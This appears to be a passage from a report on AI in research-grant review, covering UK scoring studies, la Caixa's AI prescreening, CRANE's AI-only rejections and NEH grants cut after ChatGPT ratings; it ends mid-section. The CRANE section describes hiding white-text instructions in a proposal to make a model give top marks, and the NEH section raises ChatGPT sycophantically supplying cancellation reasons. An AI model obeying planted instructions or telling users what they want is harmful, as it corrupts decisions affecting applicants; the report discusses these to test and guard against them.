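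A funder could judge the scores by how projects turned out instead of by expert opinion, but only for funded projects. Even good projects can fail through bad luck, for example when a promising vaccine has unexpected side effects. Ding and colleagues tried this approach, using publications from accepted proposals as the outcome. The AI ranking did no worse than the human one, but neither clearly separated the proposals that led to many publications from those that led to none.

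Yusuf and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still use experts as the standard, because experts at least have specialist knowledge and nobody has a better measure. This standard is reasonable for deciding whether to investigate a model further, but it is a weaker basis for rejecting applicants, because the model may only reproduce the reviewers' tastes.

### Planting flaws in real proposals

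Another kind of test checks whether a model detects that a proposal has been made worse, which doesn't require knowing how good the original was. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six computer science proposals to EPSRC and devised 42 ways to weaken them. They inflated budgets, squeezed work into impossible timetables, replaced key staff, swapped project partners for irrelevant organisations and removed explanations of acronyms. In some versions they instead changed the funder's call so that the proposal no longer fitted it.

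They then had an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters review the flawed proposals in three ways. In the first, it read the whole proposal at once, and in the second, it reviewed each section separately. In the third, it wrote reviews as a "council" of five characters, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, then ranked and combined them. Three other AI models judged whether each review had criticised the planted flaw, and two of the three agreed perfectly with a person on a sample of 50.

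Overall, the reviews caught 21% of the flaws. Reviewing section by section worked best, with a detection score of 0.29 (1 means catching every flaw), compared with 0.17 for each of the other methods. The council used far more computing than a single reading but performed no better.

The types of problem the model missed matter more to a funder than the overall rate. The model caught mismatches with the call most often, at 0.41, though Thorne and colleagues suspect that it had seen many similar calls in training and noticed the odd wording. Problems of clarity scored only 0.06, and no review objected to the missing explanations of acronyms. Language models are good at working out what an unclear text probably means, which is a handicap when they have to point out that it is unclear. The reviews also mostly missed when a team had been weakened, but they raised many detailed points about data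 protection and environmental sustainability that experienced UKRI reviewers considered too minor for a panel.

The model gave different scores when it repeated the reviews. When it reviewed whole proposals, only about 14% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between proposals, and the rest was noise. When it reviewed them section by section, the share rose to 50%. A funder could average many runs, as in the UK scoring study, but this reduces only the inconsistency and doesn't correct errors the model makes in every run, such as missing an unrealistic timetable.

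Six proposals from one university are too few for firm conclusions, and Thorne and colleagues did not check how many of the same flaws human reviewers would catch. But before using an AI screening tool, a funder could easily repeat the method on its own proposals and compare the results with those of some human reviewers. An especially useful test would be to change details that shouldn't matter, such as using a different university name or less fluent English, and see whether the score changes.

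### Using AI to check the reviewers

An independent AI score might help to expose any bias in expert scores. Yusuf and colleagues suggest this use, as do Sandström and Thelwall. Staff could look again at an application that the AI ranked high and the reviewers ranked low, in case it had drawn several harsh reviewers.

The AI scores tested so far are too weak to identify individual applications for rereading efficiently. With a correlation of 0.26, nearly a third of the experts' top tenth fall in the AI's bottom half, and as many of the experts' bottom tenth fall in its top half. Staff would have to reread all of these applications, and many of the conflicts would reflect only the AI's mistakes. Consistently harsh reviewers are not the main problem either. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Hesselberg and colleagues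 calculate that correcting for every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

The idea is more promising for whole groups of applicants. A funder could remove names and institutions from a few thousand past applications, have a model score them, and check whether reviewers marked women lower than men with similar AI scores. Random errors largely cancel out across so many cases, so even an imprecise score could reveal a pattern. The Swedish applications would have suited this test, but Sandström and Thelwall measured only how well the AI scores agreed with the experts' scores.

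Comparing AI scores with expert reviewers' scores can reveal the reviewers' bias only if the AI doesn't have the same bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI in peer review, cites another audit in which AI reviewers of machine-learning papers consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. If the expert reviewers shared that preference, the comparison would not reveal it.

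A funder that wants to replace expert reviewers with AI will choose the model that agrees with them most, but checking reviewers' scores requires a model whose errors differ from theirs. The same validation result therefore can't justify using a model for both purposes. Disagreement between the AI and the reviewers is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the AI is right.

### The trial of four AI roles

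The UK scoring study came out of a larger trial by the Open University with the universities of Sheffield and Salford. UKRI's Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, paid about £200,000 for it. According to the Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, the trial covers four roles for AI: removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the human reviews into a summary judgement (a "meta-reviewer"), and scoring each criterion, such as originality, with a separate specialist "agent".

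The evidence so far differs by role. For screening out weak proposals, the scoring study supports at most cautious rejection of the very lowest-scoring ones, with a person checking each case. Thelwall and his colleagues suggest fast-track rejection of the weakest proposals and point to the pilot that the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain ran alongside a real funding call.

The case for using AI as a third reviewer looks better, because a correlation of 0.19 is not far below 0.24. But an odd bias against acoustic methods would affect only a few proposals if one human reviewer had it, and every proposal using those methods in the round if the AI had it. Such a bias would barely change a correlation averaged over thousands of applications.

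The scoring study did not test meta-reviewing or specialist agents. The closest evidence on agents comes from the council of characters in the planted-flaw experiment, and it was discouraging. A meta-reviewer would need a different test, such as checking whether its summary keeps a well-founded objection that only one of three reviewers raised.

Yusuf and colleagues also mention small or emergency grants, where expert review may cost too much or take too long, and calls where funders now choose partly by lottery. An AI that is slightly better than chance would, on average, pick proposals that experts prefer to those picked by lottery. However, funders use lotteries partly because they are impartial, and losing one draw doesn't affect an applicant's chance in the next. An AI that marks down an applicant's style may reject that applicant every time.

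The team promised a blueprint for funders by October 2026. On 30 September, the Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi's leadership in AI for Metascience* announced two follow-on projects about AI in review. One will build a toolkit that lets UKRI simulate how AI-assisted shortlists and mixtures of human and AI reviews would change rankings and workload. Neither these simulations nor UKRI's planned comparison with its past decisions can show how officers will behave when they see the scores.

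The other project, TRUST-AI-PR, is an 18-month study, starting in December 2026, of how people could manipulate AI assessments and how to prevent it. Past proposals, such as those from 2023 in the UK study, are a poor guide to this problem because applicants wrote them for human readers. Once applicants know that a model will score them, some will run their drafts through similar models and submit the version that scores best. A correlation of 0.26 on old applications might then be lower on new ones, and a funder would find out only by continuing to send some of the rejected proposals to experts.

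## The la Caixa Foundation: AI screening with two human reviewers

In 2022 the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, tested an AI screening system alongside a real funding call. It still sent experts every proposal the system would have rejected, so the trial showed which good proposals would have been lost. Since 2023 the foundation has used the system to reject proposals, and experts no longer score the rejected ones. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation or for two companies it hired, but they are open about the system's faults.

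The system screens applications to CaixaResearch Health, the foundation's main call for biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. Grants run for three years and are worth up to €500,000 for one organisation or €1 million for a consortium. In 2023 about one applicant in 15 succeeded. Around 200 experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and the best 80 or so go on to interviews. Reviewers had complained of receiving weak and immature proposals, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a report in Nature. In the same digest, Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation said of the screening, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected."

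### Three models and two people

The foundation's system uses three small language models pretrained on biomedical texts. The foundation trained them further on past proposals to this call and their peer-review scores. Unlike the models in the UK study, which gave marks based on the funder's criteria, these models use no criteria. They receive the scientific text but no personal data or information about the team's background.

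Each model sorts new proposals into three classes by their likely peer-review score. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54, the middle class 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class anything higher. The foundation retrains the models every year, and the boundaries can shift slightly.

The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In the 2022 trial, only 116 of the 216 proposals that at least one model put in the bottom class met this condition. Requiring all three to agree protects applicants from the quirks of a single model. It protects them much less from bias in the old scores, because all three models learned from those scores and two are versions of the same model.

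Two "eligibility reviewers" who have served on the call's selection committees then read each flagged proposal, though much less thoroughly than a peer reviewer would. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing the proposal, it goes to peer review like any other. A proposal is therefore removed only if three models and two people agree. The human check is also a legal precaution, since Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

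Sending a flagged proposal to peer review when just one reviewer doubts the AI's flag, rather than requiring both to doubt it, can save many more proposals from rejection at this stage. Suppose each reviewer doubts the flag on one in five of these proposals, independently of the other. Then 36% of flagged proposals will go to peer review, compared with only 4% if both reviewers had to doubt the flag.

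### What the reviewers can learn about a flag

The foundation has developed charts to show eligibility reviewers, and eventually applicants, which parts of a proposal led to the flag. Each model estimates the probability that a proposal belongs in the bottom class. The charts show a "quality score" equal to 1 minus that probability, so a proposal with a 70% probability scores 0.3.

The system calculates the score for the full text, for each section alone, and for the full text with one section left out. One chart compares each section's score with the average for that section across the call. In an example from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the abstract and methodology are strong, and the work plan and the section on limitations are weak. A second chart shows how the overall score changes without each section. The same proposal scores higher without its section on ethical and social implications.

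This shows a reviewer where to look, but not what is wrong. The ethics section may have lowered the score because it is careless, or only because its wording resembles that of proposals that did badly for other reasons. The name "quality score" is also misleading, because the score measures resemblance to past proposals. When the eligibility reviewers asked what criteria the models used, the foundation told them there were none, only statistical similarities. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider the weak explanations the system's major limitation.

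### The 2022 trial

During the trial, all 546 eligible proposals went through the normal process, so the AI could not harm any applicant. Separately, eligibility reviewers read the 216 proposals that at least one model had put in the bottom class, mixed with 13 that no model had put there. The reviewers knew that some of the proposals were unflagged. The foundation then compared their decisions with the results of the normal process.

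The eligibility reviewers kept 30 of the 116 proposals flagged by all three models and left 86 for removal. One of the 86 won a grant in the real call, although the peer reviewers had disagreed about it because some thought its impact would be too local. The eligibility reviewers also agreed to discard one of the 13 unflagged proposals, and that one won a grant too. Both projects were very different from those that usually succeed in the call.

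In live use the second mistake could not have happened, because unflagged proposals go straight to peer review. It is still worrying because the reviewers misjudged the proposal on a quick reading, without a flag to mislead them, although they may have assumed it was one of the many flagged ones. The foundation relies on these reviewers to recognise good proposals that look unusual, but it chooses them partly because they know what kind of project normally wins. The models learned from the same history of past winners, so people and models are likely to overlook the same proposals.

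Comparison with chance is a better test of the system than the share of removals that could be called correct (85 of 86, or 99%), as it was for the imagined foundation's 98%. The call typically funds about 30 projects a round. Removing 86 of the 546 proposals at random would lose about five of those projects, and would lose one or none only about one time in thirty. The system probably does better than random removal, but the evidence is one round with one lost grant.

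The number of losses is low largely because the foundation removes so few proposals, so the result also doesn't show that the models are especially good. By the same rough calculation as for the UK applications, a model with a correlation of only 0.26 would lose about two of the 30 if it removed the lowest 16%.

### The live rounds

The foundation first used the system for real in the 2023 call. The figures for 2025 come from Briefly.

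| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued | Removed | Share of flagged proposals rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |

The 2026 call kept the combination of an algorithm and two human evaluators, according to a listing by fundsforNGOs, a website that advertises grants.

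The reviewers overrule the models in 38% of cases, so they do more than approve a list, unlike the officer who signs 400 rejections in an afternoon. That rate might look alarming by the standard of the EU's data protection supervisor, which warns against systems that need frequent human correction. But a proposal is rescued if just one of the two reviewers is unsure, so a rescue doesn't mean that either of them thought the proposal was good.

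The totals don't show why the rate rose. Some of the increase could be due to chance. The reviewers may have been more careful in 2023 because agreeing to discard a proposal ended the application, whereas in the trial it had no effect on the applicant. The models may also have flagged more proposals that were worth defending.

None of the 30 proposals that the reviewers rescued in the trial reached the interviews. One of the 35 rescued in 2023 did, but it didn't win a grant. At the call's usual success rate, 65 ordinary proposals would have won about four grants, so the models were mostly right even about the proposals that the reviewers rescued. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues present these results as evidence of how important the reviewers are, but none of the proposals they rescued in those two rounds won funding, and in the trial they missed the one they should have saved. The 35 applicants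 rescued in 2023 did get a full peer review, which has some value to a researcher who wants to try again.

The eligibility reviewers doubted that the screening was worth the effort. In 2025 it removed 76 proposals, which cut the number going to peer review by 11%. Each removed proposal would have gone to three or four experts, so the foundation avoided at least 228 full reviews. To achieve this, the eligibility reviewers did 244 short readings, two for each flagged proposal.

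The reviewers suggested a lottery among proposals that pass the initial screening, as a cheaper and fairer method. The foundation replied that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a lottery might fund some of them. It did not want a lottery after peer review either, because it values the interviews, which in 2020 moved proposals by an average of almost four places in a ranking of 12. It also argued that even a small reduction helps its reviewers, and that larger programmes or other funders could save more with the same method.

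### Removed proposals leave no result behind

The foundation learned about the lost grant in 2022 only because the proposal went to peer review anyway. In 2023 and 2025 it removed 139 proposals, which therefore got no peer-review score. If the trial's error rate still applied, one or two of them would have won grants. Nobody can check this estimate, and the error rate may have changed because the foundation has retrained the models since the trial.

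A funder can easily mistake the missing results for success. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the system is self-evaluating, in that each rejected proposal counts as a "win" because it needs no further human work. By that measure, the system would score best if both reviewers confirmed every flag without reading anything.

The gap also affects the training data. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues plan to add removed proposals to the bottom class when they retrain the models, because they consider these the weakest applications even without a score. Suppose a team proposes to detect early heart failure from recordings of patients' voices, and the models flag the proposal because nothing like it has done well in the call. Two reviewers agree too quickly. The next version of the models is then trained on the proposal as an example of poor work and becomes more likely to flag other proposals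 about voice recordings. No peer reviewer has assessed the idea, so there is no good score to correct the mistake.

Leaving the removed proposals out would cause a different problem, because the models would have fewer and fewer of the weakest proposals to learn from and might get worse at recognising them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues see the difficulty and rely on the human reviewers to keep the data accurate, but the data would be needed to check those reviewers' decisions.

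Proposals that only one or two of the three models put in the bottom class go to peer review without needing a rescue, so the foundation can still see how they do. In 2023 only one of them reached the interviews, and it was not funded. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take this as a sign that less strict flagging rules would also work. The result is reassuring about borderline cases, but it provides little evidence about unusual proposals that all three models reject.

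Sending a random sample of removed proposals to peer review would help with both problems. Sampling 15 of the 76 proposals removed in 2025 would have required about 45 reviews, a fifth of the number saved. The sample would show how many of the 15 scored above the bottom class, which is what the models are supposed to predict. The scores could also replace an assumption in the training data.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't need results, which is to compare the share of women among the leaders of flagged proposals with their share among all applicants. Before the trial, the foundation had looked for gender or geographic bias in its past selections and found no evidence of it. The eligibility reviewers were still uneasy, because a limited group of people had produced the old scores year after year. The foundation said it was already working to vary the group.

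### Does knowing about the flag sway the reviewers?

At a workshop after the trial, the eligibility reviewers also objected to being told that an algorithm had already rejected the proposals they were reviewing. They argued that they could not then approach a proposal neutrally, which is again a concern about automation bias. They discussed whether the foundation should hide the flag from them.

The foundation answered that discarding a good proposal does much more harm than sending a weak one to peer review, because it may lose a valuable project, whereas a weak proposal wastes only a little of the experts' time. Reviewers should therefore rescue a proposal whenever they have a reasonable doubt. The foundation also argued that hiding the flag would defeat the purpose of a quick check, since reviewers would have to do as much work as in a full review.

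The whole selection process, including interviews, costs about 3% of the programme's funding, which works out at around €1,500 per application for 2023. A wrongly rejected applicant loses up to €1 million. The foundation's own loss may be modest, because the money goes to the next project on the list, which is probably almost as good.

But the foundation's instructions on what to do when in doubt don't fully address the reviewers' fear that the flag will keep them from doubting in the first place. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the reviewers' incentive to accept the recommendation may explain why two people confirmed the removal of a project that later won a grant.

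The argument about workload is also weaker than it seems, because the foundation could mix flagged and unflagged proposals without labels and ask reviewers the same quick question about each, whether there is any reason to let experts see it. The only extra work would be reading the unflagged proposals. The trial came close to this, but only 13 of the 229 proposals were unflagged, so a reviewer who assumed that a model had rejected every proposal would have been right 94% of the time. If the foundation used a more even mixture and showed the labels to only half of the reviewers, it could measure how much the flag influences them.

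The reviewers also asked for clearer instructions about unusual work. The foundation had told them that the models may flag a proposal for being too innovative, and that it was up to them to recognise its value. They wanted the written guidelines to stress this. The request is reasonable, because the call invites "unconventional approaches to health problems", and applicants who propose them run a higher risk of being flagged.

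### The appeal that applicants did not get

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues write that researchers must be able to contest the removal of their proposals, and that applicants should be told clearly and openly that they can. They acknowledge that the foundation allows no such challenge to its ordinary peer review or eligibility checks. But they consider AI screening different, even with people involved, because the people read superficially and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. Their main concern about the whole system is that applicants cannot contest a removal or resubmit after feedback.

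The 2025 edition of the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* takes the opposite position. It divides eligibility into two parts. "Format eligibility" covers formal requirements, such as a complete application from a non-profit organisation. "Content eligibility" is the AI screening, in which two experts look at each application the model has flagged and decide whether it goes on. The rules link to the paper by Carbonell Cortés and colleagues for details. The next clause says that rejected applicants will get an email and that "No redress or appeal procedure will be admitted."

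The foundation may simply have kept its usual wording. Its separate call for healthcare research uses the same words to refuse appeals at the eligibility stage, which involves only format checks. Refusing an appeal does less harm there, because anyone can verify whether an application arrived on time or is written in English. "Content eligibility" is a judgement of merit, even if the rules place it among the formalities, because it is a prediction that experts would give the proposal a low score.

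Unlike UKRI, the foundation makes no exception in its 2025 rules for complaints about procedure. An applicant who suspected that neither expert had opened her file would have no formal way to raise the concern with the foundation. She might not know enough to suspect anything, since the rules promise evaluation reports only to eligible applicants.

The foundation does better at informing applicants before the deadline. Its rules state that it uses AI, what the AI looks for and who checks the flags, which is more than most funders disclose. Newman-Griffis and colleagues add that applicants can opt out, though the eligibility section of the 2025 rules doesn't mention this option. An opt-out would help applicants who know their proposals are unusual, but it wouldn't replace an appeal, because they have to decide before they know whether the system will misjudge them.

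In 2025, applicants rejected at the eligibility stage could apply again the next year. The rules barred researchers from leading a proposal in the following round if peer reviewers had scored their last one below 5.50, but expressly exempted these applicants. The exemption was sensible, since no peer reviewer had assessed their work.

The foundation has since dropped it. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars researchers whose proposals failed content eligibility in the 2026 round from leading one in the 2027 round, and those who fail in 2027 will be barred from leading one in the following round. The ban covers the project leader and the principal investigator at each partner institution, so one removal can affect up to five people. They may still take part in projects that others lead. The foundation now treats a predicted low score like an actual low score from at least three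 experts who read the whole proposal. A false rejection can therefore prevent a researcher from leading a funded project in two rounds, which makes the case for an appeal stronger than when Carbonell Cortés and colleagues made it.

The timetable would leave room for an appeal. In the 2027 call, the eligibility stage runs through November and December 2026 and peer review lasts from January to April, so a proposal restored in January could still enter peer review with the others. The simplest appeal would be to send the proposal to the ordinary peer reviewers. If a quarter of the 76 applicants removed in 2025 had asked for this, the foundation would have needed 57 of the 228 reviews it had saved. It would also have obtained peer-review scores for 19 of the removed proposals, which it now lacks.

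## CRANE: half the proposals rejected before a person read them

At the "la Caixa" Foundation, two people read every flagged proposal before the foundation rejects it. In the summer of 2026, CRANE, a much smaller British funder, left out that step. CRANE, the Cyber security Research and Networking Environment, is a network of researchers led by Oxford University's computer science department. It has £6 million from EPSRC, part of UKRI, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. It gives out some of this money in small grants.

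In June, CRANE (2026) invited proposals for pilot projects on the security of AI systems, robots and other autonomous technology. It had about £580,000 to distribute, enough for 11 of the largest grants (£50,000) or 58 of the smallest (£10,000). Applicants had to register by 13 July and submit by 31 July, and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September.

Two weeks after that date, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE had used AI to reject half of the proposals before anyone read them. On 5 October, CRANE committed to redoing the review for all applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). In its call document, slides for applicants and funding pages, CRANE did not name the tool, publish any test results or give the number of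 proposals removed.

One of the research topics in the call was how to avoid automation bias and "maintain meaningful human control" when people work with AI.

### What CRANE had told applicants

CRANE warned applicants in the call document, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It also assured them that reviewers would be "accountable within CRANE for their reviews" and that the award panel would make the "final ranking decisions".

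CRANE could keep both assurances while the AI rejected half of the applicants. Suppose it received 100 proposals and the tool removed 50. Reviewers would write careful reviews of the other 50 and answer to CRANE for them, and the panel would rank those 50. Neither assurance would help the applicants whom the tool removed, because nobody would have written a review of their proposals to be accountable for, and the panel would never receive those proposals to rank.

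The phrase "initial assessment" also gave applicants little idea of what was at stake. They could reasonably have taken it to mean checking word limits or matching proposals with reviewers. In slides for an online talk that month, CRANE (2026) was vaguer still, telling applicants that it might use AI tools "in our evaluation – subject to institutional limitations". Its web summary of the call did not mention AI assessment.

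Other parts of the call document are harder to reconcile with what happened. CRANE asked the award panel to identify "applications that are not fundable", but a tool that rejects half the proposals has largely taken over that job. CRANE also promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers, and to follow norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice". UKRI forbids assessors from entering any part of an application into an AI tool. CRANE could answer that "broadly" allows an exception it had announced, but a rejected applicant would still have had reasonable grounds for a procedural complaint.

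The call document gave her no appeal or complaints route, though it included an email address for questions, and CRANE kept discretion over final funding decisions. Data protection law may still have helped her, since under the ICO's draft guidance people can contest solely automated decisions that affect them significantly. Losing a £10,000 pilot grant might not count as significant, but CRANE also let early-career researchers apply for their own salaries, and a rejection could leave them without a job.

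### A human check at the point of removal

Reviewers and panels who come after an AI screen can reject a weak proposal that the tool let through, but however careful they are, they can't rescue a good one that it removed, because they never see it. With a score as weak as the one in the UK study, rejecting the lower-scoring half would remove about a third of the proposals that experts ranked in the top tenth.

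The human check therefore has to come at the stage where proposals are removed. An applicant can look for one by asking who reads a proposal at each point where it can be rejected, and whether that person can keep it in. The "la Caixa" Foundation's process has such a check at the AI screen, whatever the quality of the reading, while CRANE's had people making only the later decisions.

In the same month, UKRI announced the principle that human judgement should stay central to funding decisions. This principle has the same problem, because CRANE complied with it if "funding decisions" means only the choice of winners.

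### The case for AI triage in a small call

A small grant can take almost as much reviewing as a large one. Funders sometimes receive 5, 25 or more than 100 proposals for every award, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. With eight proposals per award and three reviewers spending two hours on each, every award takes 48 hours of reviewing, which costs £2,400 at £50 an hour. That is almost a quarter of CRANE's smallest grant.

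CRANE was also short of time and independent reviewers. It had six weeks, mostly in August, between the deadline and the results. It planned to recruit reviewers from its own membership, and only full members could apply. In a small field, the people who best understand a proposal are often its author's competitors or colleagues. An AI tool has no colleagues among the applicants, though it may have other biases.

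These are good reasons for some kind of triage, but CRANE had other ways to do it. It required every applicant to register an expression of interest, but it asked only for names, a title, keywords and a budget range. If it had also asked for a one-page outline, members could have read the outlines and discouraged weak projects before anyone wrote a full proposal.

Distributed peer review would also have suited CRANE, because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. UKRI (2026) describes this method in guidelines for a call on explainable AI. A funder can also warn applicants about limits in advance. Salmon cites the notice for a UKRI fellowship call, in which UKRI warns that it may limit numbers if it gets more applications than it can assess.

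Even with the AI tool, having people read the proposals it selected for rejection would have taken little time. CRANE limited proposals to between 1,500 and 4,000 words, depending on the grant, and one quick reading of the longest takes roughly 15 minutes. At that rate, having two people read each of 50 proposals would take 25 hours in total, or two and a half hours each if ten people shared the work.

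### What CRANE would have had to show first

Before letting a tool reject proposals, CRANE needed evidence that the tool would rarely reject one worth funding. It probably had few past proposals of its own to test the tool on, since this was the main call of its first phase. Published research could not supply this evidence. Yusuf and colleagues posted their study of UK applications on 21 September, ten days after CRANE's date for announcing results, and suggested rejecting only the weakest proposals early.

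The evidence would therefore have had to come from the call itself, through a trial like the "la Caixa" Foundation's in 2022. But a small call produces few winners, so even a perfect result would prove little. If the call had 12 winners, a tool that wrongly removes one fundable proposal in ten would still keep all 12 about 28% of the time.

This is awkward for small funders, because the calls where AI would save the most effort relative to the grants are also those where it is hardest to show that using AI is safe. Several research networks could run the same tool in trial mode and combine their results, but they would have to wait a year or two before it saved them any work.

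CRANE should also have run two tests specific to its call. The call welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals", so CRANE should have checked whether the tool scored these lower than conventional proposals that people rated equally highly. The applicants were security researchers, some of whom know how to manipulate AI systems. An applicant can hide an instruction in a proposal, for example in white text on a white page, telling a language model to give it top marks. If the tool was a language model, CRANE should have planted such instructions in test proposals and checked whether the scores changed.

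### Redrafting the clause

This version of the AI clause covers removal at every stage.

| New wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| We may use an AI tool to recommend that a proposal should not go forward. | "Initial assessment" did not tell applicants that the tool could end their application. |
| We will not remove a proposal for its quality or its fit to the call, at any stage, unless two reviewers have read it and both agree. | This puts the human check where the removal happens. Either reader can keep the proposal in. |
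| If a proposal seems late, too long or ineligible, one of our staff will confirm this before we reject it. | Formal errors need only a quick check, but software can misread a date or a word count. |
| The award panel will receive a list of all removed proposals, with the readers' reasons, and may restore any of them. | The panel can then correct false rejections as well as rank what is left. |
| When the call opens, we will name the tool, explain who can see the data entered into it, and publish our test results. | Applicants can judge the risk to their ideas, and their chances, before they start writing. |
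| We will tell each rejected applicant at which stage we removed the proposal, what the tool recommended and what the readers' reasons were. | Reviewers were accountable only "within CRANE". This lets applicants check the decision too. |
| Applicants may ask for a new review within ten working days. New reviewers will not see the tool's output, and we will not commit the money until they finish. | The original call had no appeal route, and an appeal is of little use once the money has gone. |

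The appeal would have had little effect on the timetable. With results on 11 September, the period for requests would have ended on 25 September, before the first projects were due to begin. The panel's list would take more work, mostly for proposals where the readers' reasons look weak.

No wording can make the two readers pay attention, though unlabelled, mixed batches would help here as they would at the "la Caixa" Foundation.

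### How applicants got a new review

Times Higher Education attributes the new review to a backlash from academics dismayed by the rejections, some of whom criticised UKRI, which funds CRANE. CRANE may have had other reasons, such as legal advice or pressure from UKRI, but the call document did not oblige it to look at any proposal again. Applicants should have been able to get a new review through an appeal procedure, without relying on protest and publicity.

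The applicants were well placed to protest. The tool had rejected half of them at once, and they all belonged to the same network, so they could compare experiences more easily. UKRI's involvement made the story newsworthy, even though CRANE states that its own lead and co-leads are accountable for the network. Any one of the 76 applicants, out of 714, whom the "la Caixa" Foundation removed in 2025 would find it much harder to start a protest. Early-career researchers may also hesitate to criticise CRANE in public, because its leaders sit on the panel that awards the grants.

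Protest had one advantage over individual appeals: CRANE agreed to review everyone's proposal again, including those of people who had never complained. But the budget is fixed, so a restored proposal that wins funding takes money from another. To be fair to both groups, the new reviewers should not know which proposals the tool had removed.

The new review could also supply the evidence that CRANE lacked. If CRANE publishes how many proposals the tool rejected but the new reviewers wanted to fund, other small funders will have a direct measure of false rejections. CRANE has promised to keep a record of its decisions until 2030, so it can still publish that number.

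In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page showed the call as closed, with no list of funded pilot projects. Under the original timetable, projects could last up to nine months but had to end by June 2027, so a nine-month project needed to start at the beginning of October. Unless CRANE moves the end date, the winners will have less time for their research.

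## The National Endowment for the Humanities: grants cancelled after ChatGPT ratings

CRANE's applicants protested and got a new review within about two weeks of the first press report. American scholars whose grants the government cancelled in April 2025 had to go to court, and it took them 13 months to win. They also had more to lose than rejected applicants, because the government had already awarded them the money and some had arranged a year's work around it.

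The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar subjects. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had set up in January, cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. One of them had used ChatGPT to rate the grants. The fullest account is Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the 143-page ruling that declared the cancellations unlawful. It draws on emails, spreadsheets and depositions (sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial).

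### Staff ratings and a keyword search

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff then rated every grant made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to find grants the agency might cancel. The staff review did not end any grants.

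The DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The day after the meeting, NEH sent the two men the staff ratings.

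### A yes-or-no question

Fox next looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters, or about 20 words. His spreadsheet of answers has about 1,160 rows.

ChatGPT's ratings were based only on the short descriptions in NEH's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh never opened the applications, the agency's reviews of them or the projects' websites. Fox did not define DEI for the model, and he admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Trump's orders had not defined it either, as the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out.

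These are some of the answers, with what people later said about them:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for "yes" | Later comment |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It involves "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of the period | McMahon: Dutch settlers were "most assuredly not a historically marginalized group" |
| Digitising flap books so that readers can still use the flaps | "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" | McDonald: the reason "mischaracterizes the grant" |
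| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | It concerns an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights" | Fox: the label was right, because the film is "focused on a singular race" |

The wording of the question explains much of the result. "Relate at all" sets the threshold close to zero, and a model can connect almost any cultural project with inclusion if asked. Applicants also had good reason to mention diversity, since the law that created NEH directs it to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Language models do tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested her conjecture.

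Two projects in the spreadsheet come close to a test in which only one detail changes. ChatGPT's answer was "yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, on the grounds that it would recognise their contributions. Its answer was "no" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, because "[t]his initiative focuses on veterans." The projects differed in other ways too, but the stated reasons suggest that the answers differed because of ethnicity.

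Fox was checking grants that staff had rated "not applicable", so every "yes" from ChatGPT contradicted someone at the agency. In a validation exercise, so many conflicts would be a reason to stop and read some of the applications, but Fox treated each one as another grant to cancel.

### Who made the selection

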